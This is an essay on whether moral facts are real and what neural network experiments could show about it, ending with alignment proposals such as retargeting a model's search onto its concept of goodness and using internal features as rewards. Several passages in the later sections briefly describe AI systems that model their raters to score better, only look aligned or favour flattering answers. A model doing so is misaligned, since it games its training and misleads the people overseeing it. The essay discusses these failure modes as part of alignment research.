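The philosopher Gilbert Harman argues in *Ethics and observation* that moral concepts don't seem to track something real. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton," part of the best explanation of this thought is that a proton went through the chamber. If you see children pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire, you might immediately think that this is wrong. Explaining your thought requires mentioning the children, the fire and your moral upbringing, but it doesn't seem to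 require assuming that the act really is wrong.

Similarly, we can explain why a language model calls the act wrong by citing the text it learned from and how it was trained.

*Harvard University's The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out Harman's argument in steps:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
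2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral fact.
3. No non-moral fact entails a moral fact.
4. So we can't have evidence for any moral facts.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The last step does not follow, because something can exist without leaving us any evidence. Harman himself treats the conclusion only as a serious possibility. The second premise is also broader than the cat example suggests. It would be false if moral facts helped explain some non-moral fact, even if they explained no moral observations. Harman allows this kind of indirect support for mathematics, because physicists use numbers, which nobody observes, to explain what they do observe.

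Nicholas Sturgeon rejects the second premise. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics* (2009), he proposes as a test that if an assumption is irrelevant to a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. But if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the Holocaust. Similarly, if children tormenting a cat had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been tormenting it, and you would probably not have judged their act to be wrong. Hitler's depravity and the wrongness of the children's act therefore both seem relevant to these facts.

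In these examples, changing the moral facts also changes the non-moral ones. Without his depravity, Hitler would not have had the same racism, paranoia and self-importance. Harman may instead have meant that we should keep Hitler's psychology the same and remove only the depravity. Hitler would then have given the same orders.

Sturgeon accepts that moral facts fail this stricter test but argues that protons fail it too. If physicists were badly wrong about what causes such trails, they would still think "proton" when they saw one. This reply is only partly convincing. Physicists can put the chamber in a magnetic field and check whether the trail bends as a proton's should, so the proton hypothesis predicts something beyond the original trail. It's much harder to find anything we could predict from Hitler's depravity but not from a full description of his psychology.

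### A test with conditional information

We can make the stricter comparison statistical. Let M be a moral label, Y an outcome, N the non-moral facts we know and A people's attitudes. The conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that M adds about Y once we know N and A:

I(M; Y | N, A) = Σ P(m, y, n, a) × log₂ [P(y | m, n, a) / P(y | n, a)]

The sum runs over every combination of values that occurs. The result is zero if the moral label never changes the probability of the outcome once we know the other two variables.

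Suppose 200 firms each cut wages by 10%. Researchers classify each cut as just or unjust by a standard they chose beforehand, ask the workers what they think of it, and record which firms have a strike.

| Researchers' label | Workers' view | Firms | Firms with a strike | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust | Unjust | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Unjust | Just | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Just | Unjust | 20 | 12 | 60% |
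| Just | Just | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Strikes followed 50% of the unjust cuts and 20% of the just ones, so the label alone provides about 0.07 bits of information about whether there will be a strike. But once we know the workers' view, the label doesn't change the probability of a strike. Every fraction in the formula is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the conditional information is zero.

Injustice could still cause strikes by causing workers to recognise it. Similarly, a fire can make people leave a building by setting off the alarm, even if knowing about the fire doesn't help us predict whether they leave once we know that the alarm rang. In the table, workers considered 80% of the unjust cuts unjust, compared with 20% of the just ones, so the label provides about 0.28 bits of information about their attitudes.

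We also need to check whether the label still predicts attitudes once we add more non-moral facts to N. Perhaps the researchers called a cut unjust exactly when the firm could easily have afforded the old wages. If we add this fact to N, it determines the label, so the label can't improve the prediction. A positive result may therefore mean only that we left a relevant fact out of N.

If N includes every non-moral fact, the result must be zero. Philosophers widely accept that the moral supervenes on the natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that two possible worlds with all the same natural facts must also have the same moral facts. A complete description of the natural facts would then fix every moral label, so the label would add no information. A zero result in this case therefore can't show that moral facts are unreal.

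### The comparison with temperature

Temperature would also fail a test that requires a concept to add information to a complete physical description. The positions and speeds of all the molecules in a pot of water fix its temperature, yet the temperature still seems to explain why an egg in the pot hardens.

One reason is that once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about the egg from the details of more than 10²⁵ molecules. We can measure this by reversing the test and calculating I(N; Y | M), the information that the lower-level facts N add about the outcome Y once we know the higher-level fact M. This quantity is small for a good summary, much as a natural latent accounts for the statistical dependence between the parts of a system.

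The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call explanations of this kind programme explanations. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature ensures that some molecule will. Sinclair applies their account to moral explanations, such as the claim that the revolution of 1917 was a direct result of injustices suffered by the working classes. On this view, hunger or an arbitrary arrest might have set off the revolt, but injustice made it likely that something would.

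Harman anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that we could explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and the eye, and still think that objects have colours, since it's simpler to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. He also accepts facts about the average American citizen, because we can define them precisely in terms of facts about individual citizens. But he thinks moral facts have neither advantage. We can't define them so precisely, and explaining people's moral judgments by their moral views always seems more accurate than explaining them by what is right or wrong.

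One test of whether a moral concept tracks something real is whether a moral summary predicts more than equally brief non-moral ones. This is a better standard than whether historians cite the concept as a cause, as they sometimes do with injustice, because people once cited witchcraft as a cause too. For revolutions, a rival to "the workers suffered injustice" might be "many people were hungry and blamed the government". If the rival predicted revolutions equally well across many countries, we would have little reason to think that injustice plays the role in politics that temperature plays in cooking.

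Even if a moral concept met this standard, whether it tracks something real could still be disputed. Sinclair concludes that moral explanations can't settle the debate between expressivism and its rivals, and Field (2010) argues that programme explanation doesn't justify believing in moral facts and properties. The physical example is also less simple than it looks. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that real patterns only partly explain how physics at one scale relates to physics at another. An earlier version of the paper calls the reduction of thermodynamics to the physics of many particles "hugely controversial". A real pattern could also depend on minds, which matters for moral realism.

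### Do moral facts cause moral progress?

The philosopher Andrés Luco argues that moral facts are objective natural facts and that they may have caused some of the social changes we regard as moral progress. He proposes a mechanism for this and points out that his hypothesis is compatible with research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements.

The abolition of slavery is a natural test case. Sturgeon suggests that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. This is plausible, since less suffering would probably have provoked less resistance and outrage. But the explanation seems to work just as well if we mention only the suffering, resistance and outrage.

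A naturalist can reply that the injustice of slavery consists of facts like these, much as water is H₂O. Describing the suffering would then be another way of describing the injustice, not a rival explanation. This reply lets injustice have causes and effects, but the naturalist needs an independent reason to identify injustice with these particular facts. Otherwise we could call any cause of abolition "injustice" and make Luco's claim true by definition.

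Injustice alone also can't explain why abolition came when it did, since slavery was presumably no less unjust a century before the abolition movements. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that moral progress results mainly from changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people make moral judgments. Such changes could explain the timing, but they don't rule out a role for injustice, just as the slope of a hill helps explain why a ball rolls down when someone releases it, even though the slope was there all along.

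It's also unclear how moral facts would affect history. They might lead people to reason their way to better moral beliefs, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) argues that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. If moral facts instead affected history through suffering and resistance, this problem wouldn't arise, but one could again reply that suffering and resistance explain everything on their own.

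Luco's hypothesis is compatible with existing research, but this is weak support because explanations that don't mention moral facts may fit the same research equally well. Looking only at abolition also leaves out the centuries in which the Atlantic slave trade grew. A fairer test would include institutions that expanded as well as ones that collapsed. Researchers would rate how unjust each institution was without knowing how long it lasted, then check whether the ratings predicted collapse better than a non-moral measure, such as how many people it harmed and how easily they could organise.

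The most informative cases would have victims who couldn't resist, such as young children and farm animals. If injustice weakens institutions only when its victims can fight back, a measure of the victims' power should predict collapse just as well as a measure of injustice. But if institutions that mistreat powerless victims also tend to collapse, outsiders must be responding to something about the mistreatment. Researchers would then have to find out whether that was its injustice or only suffering that outsiders had learned to pity.

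## Can this evidence decide between moral realism and its rivals?

Evidence favours moral realism over expressivism, or the reverse, only if the two views lead us to expect different things. Suppose historians found that institutions that mistreat powerless people tend to collapse because outsiders respond to the injustice itself. A moral realist would say that the outsiders had noticed a moral fact. An expressivist could accept every detail of the historians' account, but would describe the outsiders as having come to condemn the institutions.

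Experiments on neural networks could produce four findings that look relevant. Models trained on human text might share a stable moral structure, meaning they relate moral concepts to one another in the same way. Agents trained without language might have the same structure. The structure might vary with the culture that produced the training text. Or it might change when a model reasons for longer.

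The table compares what five views would lead us to expect, with constructivism divided into two versions. Naturalist realism is the kind of moral realism that says moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what helps creatures flourish. Error theory holds that people who make moral judgments are trying to say something true but systematically fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares error theorists with atheists, who think that believers make a real claim about God and are wrong. Expressivists deny that moral judgments are mainly claims. For A. J. Ayer, saying that stealing money is wrong was like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.

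| View | Human-trained models share a structure | Language-free agents have it too | It varies with culture | It shifts with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Likely, if people have noticed the facts | Likely, if the facts matter in the agents' world | Likely where people are mistaken or live in different conditions | Likely, and towards one answer |
| Response-dependence | Likely, because people respond alike | Likely only if the agents respond as people do | Likely where cultures shape responses | Likely where new information changes responses |
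| Kantian constructivism | Likely, because people reason under the same constraints | Likely only if the agents can reason about principles | Unlikely for the most basic principles | Likely, and towards shared principles |
| Humean constructivism | Likely, because people value similar things | Likely only if the agents value similar things | Likely where starting values differ | Likely, but perhaps towards different answers |
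| Expressivism | Likely, because people share many attitudes | No clear prediction | Likely where attitudes differ | No clear prediction |
| Error theory | Likely, because people share the error | No clear prediction | Likely, since no moral facts constrain beliefs | Perhaps, towards giving up moral claims |

### Why agreement between human-trained models fits every view

Models trained on human text will form similar moral concepts if people write about morality in similar ways, and every view in the table can explain why people would. Even error theorists should expect this similarity. Networks trained on theology would presumably form similar concepts of God, and atheists would predict this as confidently as believers. Similarity between models therefore barely favours one view over another, just as it barely favoured natural kinds over shared data as an explanation.

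Colour shows how agreement about a property can be stable and widespread even if the property depends on those who perceive it. Most people have three types of colour receptor. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the result can look the same as light of a single yellow wavelength because both stimulate the receptors in the same way. The two are physically different, and an animal with other receptors might see them as two colours. People with typical eyesight would still agree that both are yellow, and any language model that learned from them would also label both as yellow. One could therefore hold that being yellow is nothing more than looking yellow to such people in normal light.

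Networks trained on photographs share this dependence. A digital camera usually records three numbers for each point in a scene, chosen to suit human eyes, so the two kinds of yellow come out nearly the same. Huh and colleagues found that colours have a similar arrangement in photographs and in language models, but we should expect this whether or not colours depend on viewers. A network that received the full spectrum of light would be a better test. If it also grouped the two yellows together, the category would depend less on human eyes.

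Human text is like the photographs because human reactions shaped it before any network was trained on it. Agents trained without language are more like the network that receives the full spectrum, but their rewards can play the role of receptors. If every agent loses points when another agent hits it, all of them have something like an aversion to pain. To test response-dependence, researchers would have to vary the rewards as well as remove the language. If agents with very different rewards still formed the same concept of harm, that concept wouldn't depend on any one way of responding.

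Supporters of response-dependence could avoid even this test by saying that "good" refers to what draws approval from humans as they actually are, just as "yellow" refers to what looks yellow to us and not to bees. What other agents represent would then be irrelevant.

### Beautiful pictures

Beauty is a harder case than colour, because people disagree about it more and beautiful things have less in common. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) argues that beauty nevertheless has an objective basis. Rusnak compared one vision model, DINOv2-Large, with four others by counting the nearest neighbours they shared for photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. In every comparison, the models shared more neighbours for the attractive photographs than for the unattractive ones.

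Rusnak tested in several ways whether the models had just learned one culture's taste. One of the four models had learned almost entirely from Chinese data, and another had learned from images alone, without captions. The attractive photographs were no closer than the unattractive ones to ImageNet, a standard collection of training images, and at most layers they were further from it. Rusnak also added mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people. Models agree more about collections with few subjects, so Rusnak kept only one picture per subject in each group, and the gap remained.

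These checks make a simple explanation based on Western taste less likely. But the result concerns how similarly models represent attractive pictures, not whether they represent them *as* attractive. Two models will probably both recognise the dog in a sharp, well-lit portrait, but they may interpret a dark blur differently. If attractive pictures tend to be clearer, models could agree more about them without representing beauty at all. The control for subject matter may also be weak for the artworks, since Rusnak used a classifier trained on ImageNet to identify their subjects.

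Even a convincing representation of beauty in a network would not settle the philosophical dispute. Rusnak accepts that networks learn from images that people take, select and share, and that people favour beautiful ones. The pictures that please people could share physical features, such as balance and contrast, that a network can detect without captions. Realists and supporters of response-dependence can both accept this, but they disagree about whether those features would still be beautiful if they pleased nobody.

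### What constructivists would expect

Two chess programs that have never played each other can find the same forced checkmate because the rules and the position determine it, even though people invented the rules. Constructivists think moral agreement could arise in a similar way, from constraints that agents share when they reason about what to do.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls her version "procedural realism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Substantive realists reverse the order and hold that a procedure is correct because it tracks moral facts that were already there. Korsgaard's main argument, which develops ideas from Kant, runs roughly as follows:

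1. We can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason to act.
2. When we decide that an end is worth pursuing, our choice gives it value.
3. So we must value the source of that value, our capacity for rational choice, which Korsgaard calls our humanity.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so we must value it in them too.

If this argument works, even a member of the Mafia is committed to respecting his victims, whatever his loyalties. Critics of the third step object that what makes something valuable needn't be valuable itself. A flood, for example, makes a rescue valuable without being valuable itself. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of what it is to act at all. On her view, someone who ignores these principles isn't fully an agent, just as a building that can't shelter anyone isn't a house.

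Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, starts from the fact that people depend on one another and have no instinct that coordinates everything they do. They therefore need principles that others could follow too. A group can't coherently adopt principles that destroy the agency of some of its members, so O'Neill thinks practical reasoning rules out harming, coercing and deceiving others.

Humean constructivists agree that moral truths depend on agents but deny that reasoning alone determines their content. Sharon Street argues that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent happens to start with. She imagines a consistent Caligula who wants above all to make people suffer. On her view, he has reason to torture people and makes no logical error in thinking so. Other Humeans resist this conclusion. James Lenman, for example, requires agents to justify themselves to one another within a community.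 Street herself later explored whether every agent faces the problem of losing what it is attached to, and whether compassion might be the best solution.

Kantians and Humeans therefore seem to predict different results for the fourth finding. Researchers could give reasoning systems very different starting values, including Caligula's, and have each one make its values as consistent as possible. The result would favor Korsgaard's view if all the systems came to reject coercion, and Street's if Caligula's values survived.

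But Korsgaard's argument concerns what agents are committed to, and an agent can fail to notice its commitments. If the artificial Caligula didn't reform, a Kantian could say that it had reasoned badly or wasn't really an agent. If it did reform, a Humean could say that some humane value from its training text had survived. The experiment would be informative only if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as an agent, as good reasoning and as removing the old values.

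### Agents without language and variation between cultures

Realists can explain moral differences between cultures by saying that some people may be mistaken, or that the same moral facts may require different conduct in different conditions. For example, a rule against washing with drinking water makes sense in a desert but not beside a lake. The philosopher David Copp combines realism with a form of constructivism. He holds that the true moral standards are those a society would be rational to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. If he is right, the true standards themselves can differ between societies.

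Moral variation counts against realism mainly when it persists among people who live in similar conditions, know the same non-moral facts and have reasoned carefully. The multilingual studies by Hu, Farid and their colleagues don't isolate this kind of variation, because they compared what models do in languages that differ in their speakers' conditions and information and in the quality of the training data.

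Even if agents trained without language learned to recognise free-riding, which the missing experiment is meant to test, the result would be compatible with both error theory and expressivism. An error theorist could accept that free-riding is real, since the theory denies only that it is wrong. An expressivist could also treat the agents' concept as a description, and add that humans condemn free-riding because condemnation helps them cooperate.

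The finding would matter more to a dispute about how people could come to know moral facts. Street argues that realists face a dilemma, because evolution has deeply influenced our values. If evolution had nothing to do with independent moral truths, it would probably have led our values away from them. If realists reply that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, they are making a scientific claim that she considers unacceptable. A realist who trusts a language model's moral concepts faces a similar problem, because the model is trained to predict text, not to be morally accurate.

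*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the second option and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Language-free agents could help this defence. If fairness consists partly of a pattern of mutual benefit, and agents reliably learn to detect that pattern because doing so benefits them, then we would have a mechanism by which selection could lead to knowledge of fairness. The realist would still need a separate argument that fairness does consist partly of this pattern.

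### Davidad's realism and Byrnes's anti-realism

Some people think that the behaviour of AI systems already supports a kind of realism. davidad, who has debated with Alfour whether models have grasped an abstraction of good, explains what he thinks goodness is in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer called Vals.

Davidad's theory relies on Schelling points, options that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. For example, two friends who get separated in a station might both go to the main clock. He thinks minds in different possible worlds can cooperate without contact by choosing which other worlds to simulate. He thinks they would settle on a common policy about which ways of living to favour, and that the ethical ways of living are those favoured by the largest coalition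 of cooperating minds. He infers that this coalition's policy must benefit everyone and value diversity, because its members can't invade one another's worlds.

He expects independent minds to come to value compassion, consciousness and the relief of suffering, and people's different paths of reflection to converge. He accepts that moral disagreement is some evidence against this. But physicists also disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and we don't conclude that physics has no laws. The comparison gives his view only limited support, because physicists agree on a vast number of experimental results and broadly on what would count as a new one.

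One reader of the dialogue called the theory "a promissory note", because davidad hasn't shown that "the largest coalition" is well defined or that its values are compatible with human flourishing in the near term. It's also unclear whether the theory is a form of realism. The Schelling point doesn't depend on any particular mind, and davidad describes it as independent of minds. But it depends on what minds in general would choose, which makes the theory resemble constructivism.

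The theory also predicts little about agents without language. In a discussion with Vals, davidad says he thinks that training on human literature makes the set of starting points from which a system would reach goodness large. For a network trained from scratch only on rewards, he thinks it would be almost impossible to design rewards that lead there. If simple agents in a simulated orchard never formed moral concepts, he could therefore say that he had expected this.

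Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes nearly the opposite view. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, argues that all human motivation ultimately comes from innate drives, which make pain bad and food good when we're hungry. Other drives underlie compassion, revenge and the wish for admiration. He thinks we care whether oppressed people get justice because earlier experience has connected the idea of justice to such drives. If there were a moral truth independent of these drives, he argues, human reflection would reach it only by "a happy coincidence".

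Byrnes also doubts that reflection leads to a definite answer. Moral reflection can change its own rules along the way, whereas in mathematics the axioms determine which theorems follow, however someone searches for the proofs. Someone who comes to admire careful analysis will weigh later arguments differently from someone who comes to admire trusting their gut. Even if each person's reflection reached a stable conclusion, those conclusions would probably differ, because people's drives differ in strength. Someone with a strong drive for revenge and a weak one for compassion might never agree about prisons with someone whose drives are the reverse.

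In *Response to nostalgebraist*, a reply to a blogger, Byrnes argues that cooperation doesn't require kindness. Companies that don't care about one another's profits can still work together by using contracts, escrow and audited accounts. If language-free agents learned to recognise free-riders, he could therefore reply that they might do so only to protect themselves, as a company does when it checks a partner's accounts. He also cites highly capable sociopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't have to bring compassion.

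The sociopaths are evidence against the view that moral facts motivate every intelligent being who knows them, but not against forms of realism on which people can know moral facts and not care. Byrnes's account of drives, which explains why people value what they do, is also compatible with some forms of realism. A naturalist could accept all of it and still hold that compassion, unlike revenge, happens to respond to something that matters.

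### What happens when reasoning goes on for longer

There are several positions between davidad's and Byrnes's. Wei Dai lists six possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* and doesn't claim to know which is right:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values.
2. There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind, so beings end up with shared moral values alongside values of their own.
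3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about the right way to turn one's emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do this, but each person's reflection would still reach a stable result.
5. Reflection doesn't settle down, and its outcome can depend on whether someone drank coffee first or in which order they met the arguments.
6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational.

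Wei Dai excludes agreement reached by bargaining from his first alternative, so the coalition davidad describes might produce universal agreement without making that alternative true.

Researchers could measure some of the differences between these possibilities. Suppose they had many copies of a model reason at length about how much a pig's suffering matters, on a scale where 100 means it matters as much as equal human suffering. Half the copies start near 70 and half near 20, and every copy reads the same arguments in a random order. The table gives three possible results.

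| Copies that started near 70 end at | Copies that started near 20 end at | Alternatives it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 48 to 52 | 1 or 2 |
| 68 to 72 | 18 to 22 | 3 or 4 |
| 10 to 90 | 5 to 95 | 5 |

The third result would support Byrnes's suspicion that the outcome depends on the path. The first would support davidad's view, but only weakly, because copies of one model share all their training and might have learned to give moderate answers to controversial questions. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models trained on writing from different societies, and even then the results would be evidence about models, and not directly about people.

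No version of the experiment could separate the third alternative from the fourth, because in both, each starting point could lead reliably to its own result. They differ on whether someone who reached a stable result could still have reflected in the wrong way, which the final scores don't measure.

The table leaves out a possibility raised by error theory, the view that all moral claims are mistaken. If that view is right and careful reasoning exposes mistakes, a model that reasons for long enough might stop making moral claims. But a model that kept making them would hardly refute error theory, because people can hold on to a useful or familiar error indefinitely.

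### From research directions to authority

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes treating metaethical positions as research directions. Waldner imagines a space of all morally meaningful distinctions, of which human judgment captures only a part. Realists would search this space for features that remain stable, relativists would study how context distorts them, and constructivists would study how institutions help some of them persist. Waldner suggests using methods such as sparse autoencoders and texts from different cultures.

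This is useful for generating experiments but does little to judge between the philosophical positions. Kantian constructivists also expect stable features, and supporters of response-dependence expect them wherever creatures respond alike. The effect of institutions is a social science question that a realist could study just as well. A result would therefore favour realism only over rivals that predicted something else.

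Researchers can test a metaethical view when its supporters add a claim about what minds will do, such as that careful reasoners reach the same moral conclusions from any starting point, or that agents with different rewards form different concepts of harm. If experiments contradicted one of these claims, its supporters would have to give it up or explain the failure. They could still keep the more general view that there are moral facts or that moral judgments express attitudes.

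No experiment of this kind can show that we have reason to follow a stable pattern whether or not we want to. Suppose that every system tested, with or without human language, arrived at the same moral structure, and that it included a rule to strike back harder than one was struck. Most of us wouldn't conclude that excessive revenge is good. We would ask what reason there is to follow the rule, and a Caligula who consistently valued cruelty could ask the same about a rule of kindness. People who accept the same experimental results could still respond to him differently. A realist would say that some facts are reasons for everyone, and Korsgaard would say that he commits himself to the rule by acting at all. Street would say that he may have no reason to follow it. Byrnes would oppose him anyway, because opposing cruelty doesn't require a universal truth that condemns it.

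## Could an AI system be given its own concept of goodness as its goal?

Engineers can't wait for philosophers to settle whether moral facts exist before they give an AI system a goal, and nobody has written a definition of goodness that is safe to use. One proposal avoids the need for a definition. If a model has formed a good concept of human values by learning to predict text, engineers could find that concept inside the model and make it the system's objective.

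A model, like the fraudster, can understand what is good without acting on it. So besides an accurate concept of goodness, engineers need a way to make that concept guide what the system does.

### Hoping that training finds the concept

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considered whether an AI system could acquire its own concept of goodness as its goal without anyone planning it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could identify which parts of it were the values. Concepts can be easier to locate in neural networks, because some networks represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction even though they learned only to predict. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would come to represent human values in a similarly simple way.

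Developers would then train a system on data about what people want, such as ratings, and let it draw on what the first network had learned. Ratings never capture human values exactly. But if they are noisy enough, the first network's concept of human values may predict them as well as anything else the system could easily find. Training may then settle on that concept, in which case the system would be using human values as "a proxy for our proxy", the ratings.

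For this to work, the data must be good enough to favour human values over unrelated goals, but too poor to reveal how the ratings came about, because a system that could learn this would score better by modelling the raters. Wentworth warned that no data may meet both conditions, and gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the network has the concept. Multiplying by the 0.7 chance that it does gives 7 to 14%. His overall estimate was about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only looked right, because developers would keep whichever versions looked right to them.

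### Changing what a system searches for

Wentworth's later proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), relies less on luck. He assumes that the system has a concept of whatever people want it to aim at, and that it contains a general search process, which can take any goal and look for ways to reach it. Engineers would locate both and make the concept the goal of the search. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

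In the comments on the post, he argued that people have such a process. One person he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and set the rules for an online forum, all in the same job. A mind that can do this must have some ability that works for many goals.

One critic replied that capable systems will rely more on learned shortcuts than on search. A computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so the result depends heavily on which few plans it generates, and changing the goal may not change those plans. Another critic argued that the chess program Stockfish's shortcuts for judging who is winning would be of little use if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible.

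Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for any goal in the same environment. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful first estimate of the length of the route, wherever the exit is. Real systems probably use both general shortcuts like this and shortcuts specific to their original task. A retargeted system would then pursue human values less skillfully than it had pursued its original task, which could put it at a disadvantage against systems that kept their original goals.

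Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also guessed that "what the user intends" would be an easier target than human values.

### Attaching value to a learned concept

Byrnes proposed a similar plan in 2023 for a hypothetical kind of AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. One part of such a system would form thoughts, and another would give each thought a valence. Byrnes compares the plan to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is wonderful. If you took this to heart, you might collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose anyone who planned to blow up the moon. Only the valence of "the moon" would have changed, but that change would affect every thought that includes the moon.

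Engineers would do the same with "human flourishing" by letting the system learn from videos and language, finding the activations that represent the concept, and setting their valence very high. In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose human flourishing has a valence of 10 and everything else has 0. If flourishing makes up 60% of the thought of opening a clinic, that thought has a valence of 6. The thought of sorting paper clips has a valence of 0 because flourishing is not part of it.

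Byrnes claimed only that he had no strong reason to think this wouldn't work. By the end of 2025, he had written in *My AGI safety research* that the plan had "severe issues" that might have no solution. He is also uneasy about creating a motivational system unlike that of any person or animal.

It's not clear what would play the role of valence in a language model. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes one candidate, a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks the model's estimate of how well it will do on its current task. This direction affects whether the model continues with an approach or tries another. But a burglar can also expect a burglary to go well, so the direction doesn't represent moral goodness. The paper suggests that further training could shape what the model treats as valuable, and that developers might use this to give it better values.

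### Internal concepts as training signals

Researchers have already begun to use models' internal representations in training, although not yet to make a model good. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe two methods from 2025 that keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. One, by Chen and colleagues, adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself. The other removes the direction. Bhalla and colleagues show that one can also change the reward:

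r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward for an answer, s is how strongly the answer expresses the concept according to the model's activations, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer gets a reward of 3 and a frank one gets 2, and their flattery scores are 1.5 and 0. With λ = 1, the corrected rewards are 1.5 and 2, so training now favours the frank answer. Changing the minus sign to a plus rewards the concept instead, and a goodness score could be used this way.

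To test the method, Bhalla and colleagues altered the training data for 5% of prompts so that a Llama model picked up habits such as overconfidence or bringing up goblins. Correcting the reward substantially reduced these habits. They also used sparse autoencoder features to predict what a model would learn from a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Predictions for the whole collection accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed, while those for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

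*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other attempts to draw rewards from inside a model. In one of the most detailed, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of false claims made by Gemma-3-12B-IT. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first labelled claims as supported or not. Probes were then trained to predict such labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning combined these scores with Gemma's own ratings of the text's clarity and relevance.

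The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of that reduction, 13 percentage points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini as the judge would have cost an estimated $344,000.

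Goodness would be a harder subject, because a web search can often settle whether a claim is true but not whether an act is right. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to avoid human labels. They had four models, each trained only to predict text, label moral statements as true or false. For each model, an algorithm searched for labels that were easy to predict from one another and didn't contradict each other. The researchers then trained each model further on its own labels.

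The labels this search produced matched people's at least 81% of the time on a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgments. Further training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels, or slightly better. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian part.

A model's most coherent way of sorting moral statements therefore seems to be close to the human one, and developers can train the model on it without giving it the answers. But Alizadeh and colleagues measured success by agreement with human labels, and a concept of what people usually approve of would match those labels as easily as a concept of what is good.

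### Unseen victims and unhappy ghosts

Suppose an AI system shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rate them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so you rate that world as highly as one without a genocide. You give low ratings only to worlds in which news photographs show mass graves. The system could conclude that you want genocides kept out of the news.

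Wentworth uses this example in *The Pointers Problem* to explain why values are hard to specify. People care about what happens in the world, not only about what they believe is happening. They care about strangers whose fate they will never learn, so neither their ratings nor their choices fully reveal what they value. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that a system that learned only from ratings would treat unseen suffering as acceptable.

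Using an internal concept as the goal partly solves this problem. A system that knew about the hidden genocide would presumably represent the victims' suffering, so a goal based on its concept of suffering, unlike one based on predicted ratings, would take them into account.

The problem is worse when people's picture of the world is wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. A system that uses this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but its own picture may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about. A capable system should have a counterpart for each human concept that is a natural latent, but some concepts that matter to people aren't natural latents.

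A reply to *The Pointers Problem* suggests that no general rule should decide such cases. People have often discovered that something they cared about wasn't real, and they have views about how to adjust, so the system should learn how people would want to revise their values and revise its own in the same way. That seems sensible, although the system would then need a reliable concept of good revision as well as of goodness.

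### Goodness and what raters approve of

When researchers look for a concept of goodness by matching human labels, the wrong concept can fit better. If raters misjudge 5% of cases because some harm is hidden from them, the concept "good" matches 95% of their labels, while "what raters approve of" matches all of them.

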